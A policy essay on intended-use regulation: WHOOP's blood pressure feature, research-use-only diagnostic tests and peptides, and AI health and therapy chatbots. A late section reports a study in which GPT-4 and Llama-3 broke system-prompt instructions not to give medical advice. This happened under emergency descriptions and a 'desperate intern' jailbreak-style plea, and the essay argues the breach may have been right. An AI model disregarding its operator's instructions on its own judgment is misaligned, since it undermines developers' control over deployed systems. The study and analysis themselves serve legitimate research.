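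The FDA rejected this in a warning letter on 14 July, the FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). The agency argued mainly from what the feature does:

- The feature estimates blood pressure, as WHOOP itself said.
- A blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.
- The feature is therefore intended for diagnosis, whatever the company says about wellness.

The FDA had evidence from WHOOP's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and from the feature itself, which displayed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. The agency had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as medical devices even though their labels never mentioned high blood pressure. It dismissed WHOOP's disclaimers because they could not outweigh what the feature was designed to do, and added that some people were already using the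 feature to monitor their high blood pressure.

The FDA also argued that its wellness policy would not cover something so risky even if the feature were intended for wellness. Someone with high blood pressure might see a falsely low estimate and feel reassured. If a doctor then found a high reading, both might blame nerves, since some people's blood pressure rises at a clinic. The delay in treatment could lead to a stroke or heart failure.

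The advertising was good evidence against WHOOP. The company had also named its new band the WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade", according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The argument that the feature alone shows a medical purpose is harder to assess. Doctors also use heart rate and body weight in diagnosis, so the same reasoning could make a running watch or a bathroom scale a medical device. The FDA's warning about false reassurance is a better reason to treat blood pressure differently, but it concerns risk and does not show what WHOOP intended.

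In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the approach in the FDA's warning letter to WHOOP aggressive. They noted that only weeks earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, whose department includes the FDA, had told Congress that he wanted all Americans to use wearables and had named WHOOP among them. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* remarked on how quickly the agency acted, sending the letter barely two months after first meeting the company.

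In August WHOOP said it would not disable the feature. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had told the company that removing the feature was the only option.

In January 2026 the FDA changed its wellness policy to allow some blood pressure estimates, on the conditions described earlier. It closed the case on 17 June with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature "as modified", citing both WHOOP's changes and the new policy. The decision does not cover other WHOOP products or future changes to the feature.

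### When the regulator gives way

The closure letter could mean that enforcement worked, because WHOOP changed its product and labelling under pressure, or that WHOOP waited until the rules changed. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth, because the letter does not list the changes or explain how much they mattered. The new policy excludes products advertised as "medical grade", which suggests that WHOOP had to change at least some of its wording.

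The FDA decided not to enforce the rules for the modified version, but it did not withdraw its finding that the original feature was a medical device or say that its argument about diagnosis had been wrong. No court tested that argument, so a future company could challenge it much as NJOY challenged the FDA's reliance on the Favor letter.

WHOOP told the FDA what its feature did, and the two agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about how the law should classify the feature. In the Stratus case, by contrast, prosecutors used evidence to prove something that the label did not reveal. A regulator that changes its mind about classification may have reached a better view. If the old policy kept useful and accurate blood pressure estimates from people who would never buy a cuff, the FDA was right to relax it.

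But the abrupt change makes it harder for companies to take inferred purpose seriously. In July 2025 the FDA said that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function". Less than six months later, its policy treated some products that do this as low-risk. The policy requires validated readings, but the FDA had not disputed the accuracy of WHOOP's feature in its letter to WHOOP. A user with a false normal reading also faces the same danger under either policy.

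WHOOP also kept the feature running for the eleven months between the warning and the closure. A competitor that delayed a similar feature to seek clearance would have spent money and lost customers, while WHOOP did neither. That gives such a competitor a reason to launch first and argue with the regulator afterward.

The earlier calculation of a disclaimer's value can include this possibility. If a regulator backs down in half of the cases in which it reclassifies a product, and the company pays no penalty in those cases, the company with a turnover of €400 million would break even at a reclassification risk of about 32%, instead of about 16%.

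### What wins

The table compares the six main cases.

| Case | Declared purpose | Evidence against it | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facteau | Sinus spacer used with saline | Internal plans, holes sized for a steroid, sales training | 8 years from first sales to the verdict, 15 to the appeal ruling | Two executives convicted and fined, but no fraud proved |
| Travia | None | Sale of balloons outside a concert | Less than a year | Charges reinstated |
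| Storage Spaces | Incense | "Cocaine" leaflets, product names, warnings on labels | About two years from the state injunction to the appeal ruling | Search and seizure upheld |
| 23andMe | Health reports | The company's own website | More than four years from first talks to the warning letter | Order to stop marketing, followed later by clearances |
| Sottera | "Smoking pleasure" | Nicotine's effect on the body | About 20 months from the blocked shipment to the appeal ruling | FDA lost, but could use its tobacco powers |
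| WHOOP | Wellness | The feature itself, a colour-coded gauge, "medical-grade" advertising | 2 months from the first meeting to the warning, 11 more to closure | FDA chose not to enforce the rules for a modified version |

Marketing is the most common evidence and the easiest to collect, but it is also the easiest for a company to remove. The FDA got the evidence it needed about 23andMe from the company's website. Marketing may not be enough by itself, because the judge in the Stratus case told jurors they could not convict on truthful promotion alone.

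Internal documents are harder to explain away. Acclarent's specification described the steroid before the company had designed the device, so its executives could not plausibly say that surgeons had discovered the use. But a regulator has to obtain such documents first. In its letter to WHOOP, the FDA relied on the company's website, an article and the company's answers to the agency's questions, and cited no internal plans.

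A product's design was the most persuasive evidence of a false stated purpose when the product worked badly for that purpose. Stratus leaked saline, and anyone could repeat the demonstration that surgeons saw in 2008. The balloons and crackers sold with whipped cream chargers were useless to a cook. WHOOP's design was more ambiguous, because a morning blood pressure estimate could interest an athlete as well as a patient.

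This suggests that a regulator could simply test whether a product does its stated job well. Such a test would have shown that Stratus's stated purpose was false before the product was sold, if the law had allowed the FDA to check. A general chatbot sold as a writing assistant would pass because it does write well, so investigators would still need the developer's internal records.

The FDA's refusal in 2007 also helped the authorities, because it made it difficult for Acclarent's executives to say that the prosecution had surprised them. A regulator that is unsure whether it can prove a product's purpose can still write to the company to explain its view of the law, which would make any later defence of ignorance less believable.

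### The cases that never reach court

These six cases are poor evidence of how often regulators can prove a hidden purpose, because they are well-known disputes rather than a random sample, and prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win. Few companies leave evidence as clear as a leaflet entitled "Cocaine" for a product they call incense. Regulators are less likely to investigate a company that writes nothing down, trains its staff carefully and sells a product with some real innocent use, and less likely to win if they do.

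A regulator's high success rate in court can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 products have a medical purpose that their makers do not declare. The makers of 100 leave obvious evidence, and the regulator takes 20 of them to court and wins 18 cases. It has won 90% of its cases but dealt with only 1.8% of the products.

Published cases can also make enforcement look weaker than it is. The FDA sends many of its questions privately, and if a company changes its product after a telephone call, no judgment or warning letter results. The 23andMe dispute became public because years of talks failed, and the WHOOP dispute did because the company refused to back down. Other companies may have read the warning letters in those cases and quietly dropped similar plans.

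Researchers could measure these effects better if the FDA published anonymous figures on its inquiries: how many companies it contacted about an undeclared use, how many changed their product, how many changed only their wording, and how long each took. Researchers could also buy a random sample of products and test whether each works for its declared purpose, much as the inspector general's staff bought supplements and checked their labels.

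## Labels that deny the obvious use, and the laws written in reply

Prosecutors needed years to show that Acclarent's sinus spacer was meant to deliver a steroid. Other sellers print a denial on the label that hardly anyone believes. Online shops sell weight-loss drugs in vials marked "for research use only", and some provide a calculator for mixing the powder into an injection. Makers of diagnostic tests have put the same words on products that laboratories then use on patients. Sellers who labelled synthetic drugs as incense or bath salts relied on a similar denial.

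When a label denies a product's obvious use, American regulators have mostly kept the test of intent and collected evidence against the label, one seller at a time, rather than adopting laws that ignore the label. In 2011 the FDA proposed a stricter approach for diagnostic tests, under which sellers would have had a reason to stop selling if they knew a customer's real use, but it abandoned the idea two years later.

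### An exemption meant for laboratories

The label can be used honestly. A company developing a blood test has to send early versions to laboratories before anyone knows how accurate they are, and scientists looking for a gene linked to a disease need chemicals and instruments that will never produce a result for a patient. Diagnostic products supplied for these purposes are exempt from most FDA controls if they carry the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

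FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), a non-binding guidance document, explains when the exemption does not apply. The label alone does not exempt a product, because the agency considers all the circumstances of sale. Instructions for interpreting a patient's result are evidence that the maker intends clinical use, and so is helping a clinical laboratory validate the test. Sales staff routinely calling on laboratories that do no research may also be evidence of that intent. Instructions on mixing proportions or storage can be consistent with research.

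If the FDA finds that a maker intended its test for clinical use, the research label is itself an offence, because it is false or misleading. On paper, this makes a false research label riskier for the maker than an ordinary disclaimer.

The guidance also covers certification programmes, in which customers promise not to use the product on patients. The FDA treats such a promise as one factor and says it does not relieve the maker of responsibility. That seems right, since a customer who would ignore the label could also break the promise.

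### The knowledge rule that the FDA dropped

Many clinical laboratories build their own tests from research-use products, a practice the FDA has long condemned, according to Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation*. The makers can often tell which customers do this. BioCentury's *FDA issues draft guidance on research use-only IVDs* (2011) reported that, under the 2011 draft of the guidance, a manufacturer that learned of such use "should halt" sales to that customer. The draft also covered a manufacturer that had "reason to know" of the use, so a company could not protect itself by not asking customers what they did with its products.

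RAPS (2013) reported that people saw the draft as a dramatic expansion of the FDA's authority because it depended on how customers used a product rather than how the company marketed it. In August 2013 a legislator introduced a bill to limit the agency's power to block sales to such customers. The final guidance, issued that November, omitted the knowledge rule.

The FDA's notice announcing the guidance briefly explains that the agency revised the text in response to 55 sets of comments. Citeline's *Knowledge Is Not Enough For Enforcement In FDA’s Final Research-Use Dx Guidance* also attributes the rule's removal to public comments. Mullen and Gibbs (2013) give a fuller account in *CDRH Issues Final Guidance on Research Use Only and Investigational Use Only*, a commentary from a law firm that had asked the agency to remove the rule.

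At a congressional hearing on 15 November 2013, a congressman asked Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, whether he had evidence that research-use products had harmed patients. Shuren said he knew of companies promoting them for diagnosis but had no evidence of harm. He added that the agency had heard "loud and clear" that the "reason to know" standard should be dropped. The FDA dated its notice four days later, so it had probably decided before he testified.

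The lack of evidence was a weak reason to drop the rule. The FDA's own notice says that patients do not know that their diagnosis or treatment depends on a research product, so few of them could report an injury from one. If laboratories used a research-use chemical to test 20,000 patients and it gave wrong results 3% of the time, compared with 1% for a properly validated product, there would be 400 extra wrong results. Each patient would see only one of them and would have no reason to suspect the chemical.

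A better reason for caution was that halting sales of a research product could leave patients with no test where no authorised one existed. Shuren testified that when the FDA had acted against companies for promoting research products as diagnostics, an authorised test for the same use already existed. The FDA could have adopted a narrower rule, requiring makers to stop supplying clinical laboratories only when an authorised alternative was available. Instead, it went back to relying on what the manufacturer says and does.

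The outcome fits poorly with the agency's 2021 rule on knowledge of off-label use, which protects only products that already have a lawful medical use. Research-use tests have no lawful medical use, and the people receiving the results don't know that. If a company's knowledge of how its product is used should ever be enough to establish intended use, this was a good case for it.

### Weight-loss drugs for imaginary laboratories

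Retatrutide is an experimental weight-loss drug from Eli Lilly. Like several successful weight-loss drugs, it is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. In June 2023 the company announced that people taking the highest dose in a trial of 338 adults had lost an average of 24% of their body weight in 48 weeks. Within months, hundreds of merchants were offering it to Americans, according to *The “Miracle Drug” and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA* (Whoriskey, 2026), a report from the consumer group Public Citizen. The FDA has not approved retatrutide for use outside clinical trials.

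The sellers state on their websites that the product is for research only and not for human or animal consumption. Few buyers are researchers. A research director at LegitScript, a company that checks online merchants, told Whoriskey that the number of companies really selling peptides for research is "incredibly small". One customer described buying a vial labelled "not for human consumption", mixing the powder with sterile water from Amazon and learning from strangers on Reddit how to spot counterfeits.

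The label does not seem to deter buyers. *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking*, a 2026 review, suggests that for some consumers it may serve more as a legal disclaimer than as a safety warning, especially when the seller surrounds it with purity figures and testimonials. In terms of the earlier calculation, the disclaimer loses the seller almost no sales and saves the expense of testing and licensing a new drug, which hardly any online shop could afford.

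Some of the products are bad as well as unapproved. Finnrick, which tests peptides for buyers, rated 71 of 179 retatrutide vendors as "poor", "bad" or "fraud". Whoriskey counted ten reports of harm linked to retatrutide in the FDA's database for 2025 and 26 in the first five months of 2026, about six times as many per month. CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* added in October that the agency had received reports of two deaths after people took bootleg versions. Nobody has verified that the drug caused them, and reports would rise with the number of users even if the products became no more dangerous.

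### How the FDA reads through the label

In December 2024 the FDA warned four companies that sold unapproved weight-loss drugs with research-use labels, as Reuters reported. It has since sent many similar letters, including five in August 2026. One of these, FDA's *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026), shows how the agency uses a company's website as evidence against it.

Some of the evidence was plain advertising. A page comparing two drugs listed "reduces appetite and cravings" among the benefits of one and praised its "once-weekly injection for convenience". These are benefits to someone taking the drug, not to a researcher studying cells in a dish.

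The letter also quoted passages that a real laboratory supplier could have written, including one that described semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic, as "categorized under metabolic signaling research". The FDA addressed the disclaimer in a footnote, noting that the company also sold bacteriostatic water, a sterile liquid for dissolving powders, alongside a "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator". Together, the agency wrote, these provided the means to prepare an injection.

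The FDA's conclusion about Royal Peptides is hard to dispute, but a more careful seller could quickly remove most of this evidence. The table gives a rough judgement of what the customer would lose as a result.

| Evidence of human use | What a careful seller could do | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Promised weight loss | Delete the page | Little, because social media supplies the promises |
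| Dose calculator | Remove it | Little, because other sites can host one |
| Bacteriostatic water | Stop stocking it | Little, because other shops sell it |
| Drug's well-known name | Use a code name | Some confusion |
| Sales to private homes | Check that buyers are laboratories | The customer cannot buy the drug |

Only the last change would make the label true. The others split the product into parts, as an AI company might split a recruitment tool into components that each sound harmless. Sellers have already tried some of these changes. FDA's warning letter *Gram Peptides* (March 2026) records that one seller also called retatrutide "GLP-1-R peptide". Influencers use spellings such as "r3ta" to get past social media filters.

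The promises have also moved to influencers. Whoriskey found that sellers use them as sales affiliates, who explain how to inject the drug and link to the shop. A regulator can attribute an influencer's words to a seller that pays for them, but it has to find the payment first. One influencer with about two million followers may recommend a company simply because he likes its product; Whoriskey could not establish whether the company gives him anything.

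### Warnings, lawsuits and prison

The FDA's letters have had a modest effect. Between December 2024 and May 2026, the agency warned 14 companies about selling retatrutide. Whoriskey checked all 14 that May and found that eight still sold it. Another three had apparently dropped retatrutide but still advertised other unapproved peptides, and only three had stopped selling unapproved peptides.

Even if all 14 were among the 179 vendors that Finnrick lists, the six that stopped selling retatrutide would be about 3% of those vendors. Public Citizen campaigns for tougher enforcement, but its count is easy to check because the letters and websites are public.

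A snapshot in May might also have been too early to show the effect of the latest letters. The FDA warned Gram Peptides and Pink Pony Peptides on 31 March. A month later, a woman associated with Pink Pony assured customers in a video that the company was "still in action". In July, Grabish (2026) reported in *FDA puts former Rancho Santa Fe pharmacist on notice* that the former pharmacist behind Gram Peptides had agreed to stop selling unapproved weight-loss injections.

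Criminal cases are much rarer and more frightening. The FDA warned Paradigm Peptides in 2022 about its health claims. The company replied at once that its products were not for human use, received a second warning two years later and carried on. Prosecutors brought charges in October 2025. 95.3 MNC's *Illinois man, Indiana woman sentenced in federal illegal drug sales case* (2026) reports that the operator received 70 months in prison and had to forfeit $5 million, and that his sister received 16 months.

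Both had pleaded guilty to selling unapproved drugs with intent to defraud and mislead, the element the jury in the Stratus case rejected. The Justice Department's *Massachusetts couple sentenced* describes another pair, who imported drugs from China using false addressees and relabelled them "For Research Purposes Only". Each was sentenced to a year and a day. These cases show that the label does not protect a seller who has also deceived the authorities in other ways. They are less informative about a shop that imports openly, pays its taxes and never mentions the human body.

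Forfeiture may deter sellers less than the headline figure suggests. If a court takes only what a seller earned illegally, a seller who is caught ends up roughly where he started, and the rest keep their money. Deterrence then depends mostly on the threat of prison, which is weak if more than 100 companies sell retatrutide and the government has charged very few people for selling it.

The FDA cannot easily bring more cases because it has to work with the Justice Department to seize goods, obtain an injunction or prosecute. A former FDA lawyer told Whoriskey that to create a credible deterrent, the agency would need powers it could use faster and many more lawyers. In *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*, Reed (2026) reports that the head of a trade group for compounding pharmacies saw no "stomach in Congress" for paying for more enforcement.

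Lilly has tried to fill the gap. By August 2026 it had filed six lawsuits, was referring thousands of vendors and other businesses to the authorities, and was pressing card processors and social media companies to cut sellers off. Reed reports that its efforts to stop sellers have had little effect so far. If it worked, cutting off card payments would get around the label, because a payment company can refuse to handle retatrutide sales without proving what anyone intended.

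### Rules that leave the label out

Some official rules already don't depend on what the seller says about the product. In June 2026 Alabama's medical board told physicians that they must obtain prescription products, drugs and ingredients from suppliers that hold a permit from the state's pharmacy board, according to Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026). A doctor who injects a patient from a research vial cannot use the vial's mislabelling as a defence. The rule is easy to apply because a supplier either has a permit or does not. But it binds only doctors, so it may lead some patients to buy the same product and inject themselves.

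The federal government has gone in a different direction. In October the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced that it would not act against licensed pharmacies and physicians that compound certain unapproved peptides (prepare them for individual patients). The policy covers six peptides, including BPC-157, which is popular with fitness enthusiasts, according to Steinzor (2026), in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*. Retatrutide is not one of the six. The policy came from the health secretary's office, not the FDA.

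HHS justified its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) partly by citing the "significant interest" in these peptides and the lack of approved products. Some of that interest presumably came from the market in research vials. Four months earlier, Whoriskey had warned that officials were teaching the wellness industry to "flood the market, build an audience, and wait out enforcement". WHOOP's experience with its blood pressure feature suggests the same.

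The policy could still reduce harm. Pharmacists can lose their licences, and they know that customers intend to inject the product, so nobody has to pretend otherwise. If buyers of BPC-157 move from research shops to pharmacies, the false label will disappear from that part of the market without any prosecutions. But the FDA does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale, so patients would gain a responsible supplier but not a tested drug. Buyers who chose research vials because they were cheap may also keep buying them.

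Lilly's dispute with the FDA over retatrutide shows that a classification based on the molecule itself, which no label can change, can still lead to litigation when a company has a lot of money at stake. Lilly wants the agency to treat the drug as a biologic instead of an ordinary drug. That would give Lilly 12 years of market exclusivity and prevent pharmacies from legally compounding it, even in a shortage. The parties have gone to court, judges have disagreed, and Lilly has appealed.

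E-cigarettes are a clearer example of success. After losing to NJOY, the FDA could still use the 2009 tobacco law, which applies whatever a company calls its product. To fall outside the law's original wording, a company would have had to change its supply chain, not just its packaging, because it would have needed nicotine from a source other than tobacco.

### What a gate for peptides could look like

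Congress could write a similar rule for injectable peptides. The simplest version would list the substances and ban their sale without approval or a research permit. The FDA could then act against retatrutide sold in a plain vial as soon as a laboratory confirmed the contents, without needing screenshots of a calculator as evidence.

Sellers could get around a list, though, by altering the drugs on it. A chain of 40 amino acids has 760 variants that differ from it in a single place, counting only the 20 standard amino acids. Most would probably work badly or not at all, but a seller needs only one that works and isn't on the list. That variant could be more dangerous than retatrutide, which has at least been through trials. Sellers have little reason to do this under the present law, because changing the label takes almost no effort. A stricter law could therefore lead them to replace a known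 illegal drug with a legal variant whose effects are unknown.

Lawmakers could avoid that by defining the banned products by their effect, for example as any injectable substance that lowers appetite by acting on certain receptors. This would cover new variants automatically, but it would require evidence of an effect, which may not exist for a new molecule. It would also miss a seller whose vials contain nothing active, even if the contents were contaminated. The existing test of intent does catch that seller if he promises weight loss, so a law based on effect would need to supplement that test rather than replace it.

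The third possibility is to regulate the sale. The law could require a company that claims to supply laboratories to verify that each buyer is a laboratory and keep records for inspectors. This would solve little of the problem with diagnostic tests, because the same hospital laboratory may both do research and test patients, but it would solve nearly all of the problem with peptides, because a vial sent to a private flat is not going to a laboratory. It would also work better than the dropped FDA rule, which depended on what a maker knew or should have known about its customers.

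Some buyers would invent companies, as the Massachusetts couple falsified addressees. But false records are easier to prosecute than an ambiguous phrase about metabolic research, and honest suppliers already know who their customers are. On balance, this seems the best of the three options for peptides, supplemented by a short list of dangerous substances. It depends on very few people having a legitimate reason to buy the product, so it would be of little use for a general chatbot, which almost anyone may properly use.

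## What AI developers say their products are for, and how people use them

Unlike a shop that mails research peptides to private homes, which can hardly believe its own label, the developer of a general chatbot can often believe its stated purpose, because many customers do use the product for writing and research. But some of the same customers also show it their blood test results or confide in it as they would in a therapist, and employers use related software to rank job applicants. The record on these products is much shorter than the one on supplements, and little of it comes from courts.

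### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations. In the announcement, OpenAI described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and invited users to connect their medical records, including lab results and summaries of doctors' visits, so that the chatbot could help them understand recent tests and prepare for appointments. One of its sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?" The launch marketing also showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*.

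OpenAI had already estimated, from conversations with identifying details removed, that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The figure includes people who want a recipe or a running plan, and OpenAI did not say how many ask what is wrong with them. A hypothetical 5% would be more than 11.5 million people a week.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey suggesting that people without regular access to primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports care from clinicians and does not replace it, but some of these people may have no clinician to provide that care.

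Other developers use similar wording. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare four days after OpenAI's launch. Like OpenAI's product, it lets consumers connect their health records, and Anthropic also says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI announced a product for hospitals too, and Information Age reported that the company's new features could help clinicians make diagnoses. OpenAI can therefore offer similar technology to doctors for diagnosis and to patients for uses other than diagnosis.

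In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal*, pharmaphorum doubted that the disclaimer would calm concerns about bad advice and lighter regulation. ECRI, a nonprofit that researches healthcare, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI compiles the list with help from clinicians, engineers and other specialists, so the ranking measures expert concern, not the number of injured patients.

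### Is ChatGPT Health legally a medical device?

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article by a student fellow and a Harvard law student, argues that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device. Their argument relies on objective intent, shown mainly by the product's design and known use. They expect people to consult ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has built no guardrails to prevent this, they argue, that omission is an intentional feature of the design.

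The table sorts the public evidence by the categories that matter under the FDA's intended-use rule.

| Kind of evidence | For a medical purpose | Against a medical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statements | Offers help with test results; marketing shows questions about symptoms | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" |
| Design | Connects to medical records; doctors helped shape the answers | Also covers diet, exercise and insurance |
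| Known use | 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness | The figure does not separate diagnosis from wellness |

The argument about guardrails is the weakest part of the article, because most general chatbots answer questions about a cough, whatever their developers intend. The claim that ChatGPT Health lacks "any legitimate commitment" to its users' safety is also overstated. OpenAI says that over two years it worked with more than 260 doctors, who gave feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. Their feedback influenced how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician.

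The doctors' involvement supports the paper's conclusion better than the missing guardrails do. Software has to judge how ill someone might be before it can decide how urgently they need a clinician, and that judgement is close to diagnosis. But making that judgement is also safety work, which a regulator should be reluctant to use against a developer. The connection to medical records is fairer evidence, since a company that wanted to offer only general information would not need an individual's laboratory results.

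OpenAI's best reply is probably that a laboratory has already produced the result and the chatbot only explains it, as a health textbook would. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, also contrasts textbooks with tools that may influence clinical decisions, which medical device law covers. The comparison with a textbook works for a question such as "what is haemoglobin?", but less well when the chatbot reads a user's haemoglobin result alongside her medical history, because a textbook has no access to its reader's records.

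Epstein Becker Green write that the disclaimers help separate general health information from practising medicine without a licence, although the answers come closer to medical advice when the product is connected to someone's records. However, licensing is mostly up to the states, and a disclaimer that satisfies a state medical board would not settle what the FDA should do.

The FDA could probably show that at least one function, interpreting a user's own test results, makes ChatGPT Health a device, but it would not have to act on that finding. According to the Petrie-Flom article, the agency "should be obligated" to act because of the risk to users. However, the FDA often leaves such products alone, as it eventually did with WHOOP's modified blood pressure feature.

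### Therapy and companion chatbots

The mismatch between declared purpose and use is wider in mental health. Before its advisory committee met on 6 November 2025, the FDA summarised the market in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were also available, most of them sold as wellness products that the FDA had never reviewed. The agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference between these products and authorised devices.

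The focus on intended purpose also limited what the committee discussed. The FDA asked for advice on chatbots whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, including how to judge their benefits and risks before and after sale and how much a clinician should be involved. A chatbot sold for companionship was outside that scope, even if its users treated it as a therapist.

A company that openly declares a medical purpose takes on a lot of work. The FDA usually expects a randomised trial in which some participants use a sham app that matches the real one in everything except the treatment, because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo. Without that comparison, the agency could conclude little from figures such as the 72% of Ash users who reported less loneliness. After launch, the company would also have to report certain injuries and malfunctions.

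The company could also lose customers by declaring a medical purpose. Most of the mental health devices that the FDA has authorised require a prescription, while anyone can download a wellness chatbot at any time. A disclaimer reduced sales in the earlier calculation of its value, but it could increase sales of a therapy-like chatbot by letting people get it without a prescription.

Even a company that wants to be candid may struggle to describe its chatbot's purpose. Each of the authorised devices is for a specific condition, such as insomnia. A company cannot limit a therapy chatbot to one condition in the same way, because a user who starts by talking about sleep may go on to describe an eating disorder or thoughts of suicide. The FDA said it would need to know whether such a product was for one condition or several, because that affects the evidence it requires.

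The FDA does not enforce the rules for some software for people with a diagnosis, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious. Developers can check every exercise in such an app in advance, but they cannot check every answer a generative chatbot gives. The FDA warned that such a chatbot may invent facts, leave out important medical information or make a patient's symptoms worse.

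The harm may already be serious. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), in which Dresden researchers call for therapy-like chatbots to be regulated as medical devices, refers to documented harms, including suicides. Epstein Becker Green describes lawsuits alleging that conversations on Character.AI contributed to self-harm, including among minors. To assess those allegations, a court would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a troubled person's life.

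States have started to act without waiting for the FDA. Utah's law of May 2025 focuses on what a chatbot does, covering AI that holds conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist. It requires disclosures, limits advertising and restricts the sale of users' data. The Petrie-Flom analysis counts more than 200 state laws in 48 states but finds them narrow. Most concern transparency, consumer protection or children. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

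### Models told not to act as medical devices

A developer might try to enforce a product's declared purpose by instructing the model to stay within it. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates. The researchers' 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, describes their method.

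Researchers tested the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 in five medical settings. They told each model that it was supporting doctors, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give a specific diagnosis or instructions for treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked for advice on preventive care, described an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded with the model as a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model at each stage.

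| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the instructions | Llama-3 answers that broke the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

Both models broke the instructions more often after the first description of the emergency than after the intern's plea, which the researchers treated as a jailbreak. Because an ordinary description of a dying patient was enough to prompt the medical advice, it is hard to blame the advice on manipulative users.

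Breaking the rule may also have been the right thing to do. GPT-4 suggested naloxone for the opioid overdose and adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, and bystanders can give both. A model that obeyed its instructions would have withheld that advice. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their own table lists "give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

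Both models are old now, and current ones may follow such instructions more reliably. The study also tested only an instruction typed at the start of a conversation, which is among the weakest controls available. Developers can use stronger ones, such as a filter that checks the model's output. Meta had probably added one to Llama-3, which began to give device-like advice in four of its answers about preventive care, then replaced the text with an apology.

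### How often models say they are not doctors

A developer can also have the model repeat the disclaimer in its answers, where users are more likely to see it than in the terms of service. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that these disclaimers had almost disappeared. They put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

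The trend is less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and much of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. But all four models from 2025 had low rates. None included a disclaimer in more than 2.1% of its answers, or in any answer about test results, emergencies or medicines.

The researchers also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, included a disclaimer in about 27% of its answers on mammograms, 69% on chest X-rays and 26% on skin images. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%. Disclaimers still became rarer, but the drop was probably smaller than reported.

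Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so an answer that ended with "see your doctor" did not count. Reis and colleagues, who did count such advice, put 227 questions from real patients to four popular models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was more urgent for more urgent cases.

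| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | A statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to see a professional | 97% |

These results are compatible, because the models mostly stopped describing their own limitations but still sent people to doctors. Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful to a patient than a disclaimer, because it tells her what to do next. The referral rate may be higher than in everyday use, though, because Reis and colleagues selected people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them. They also used GPT-4o to grade the answers, including its own, and its grades had moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors.

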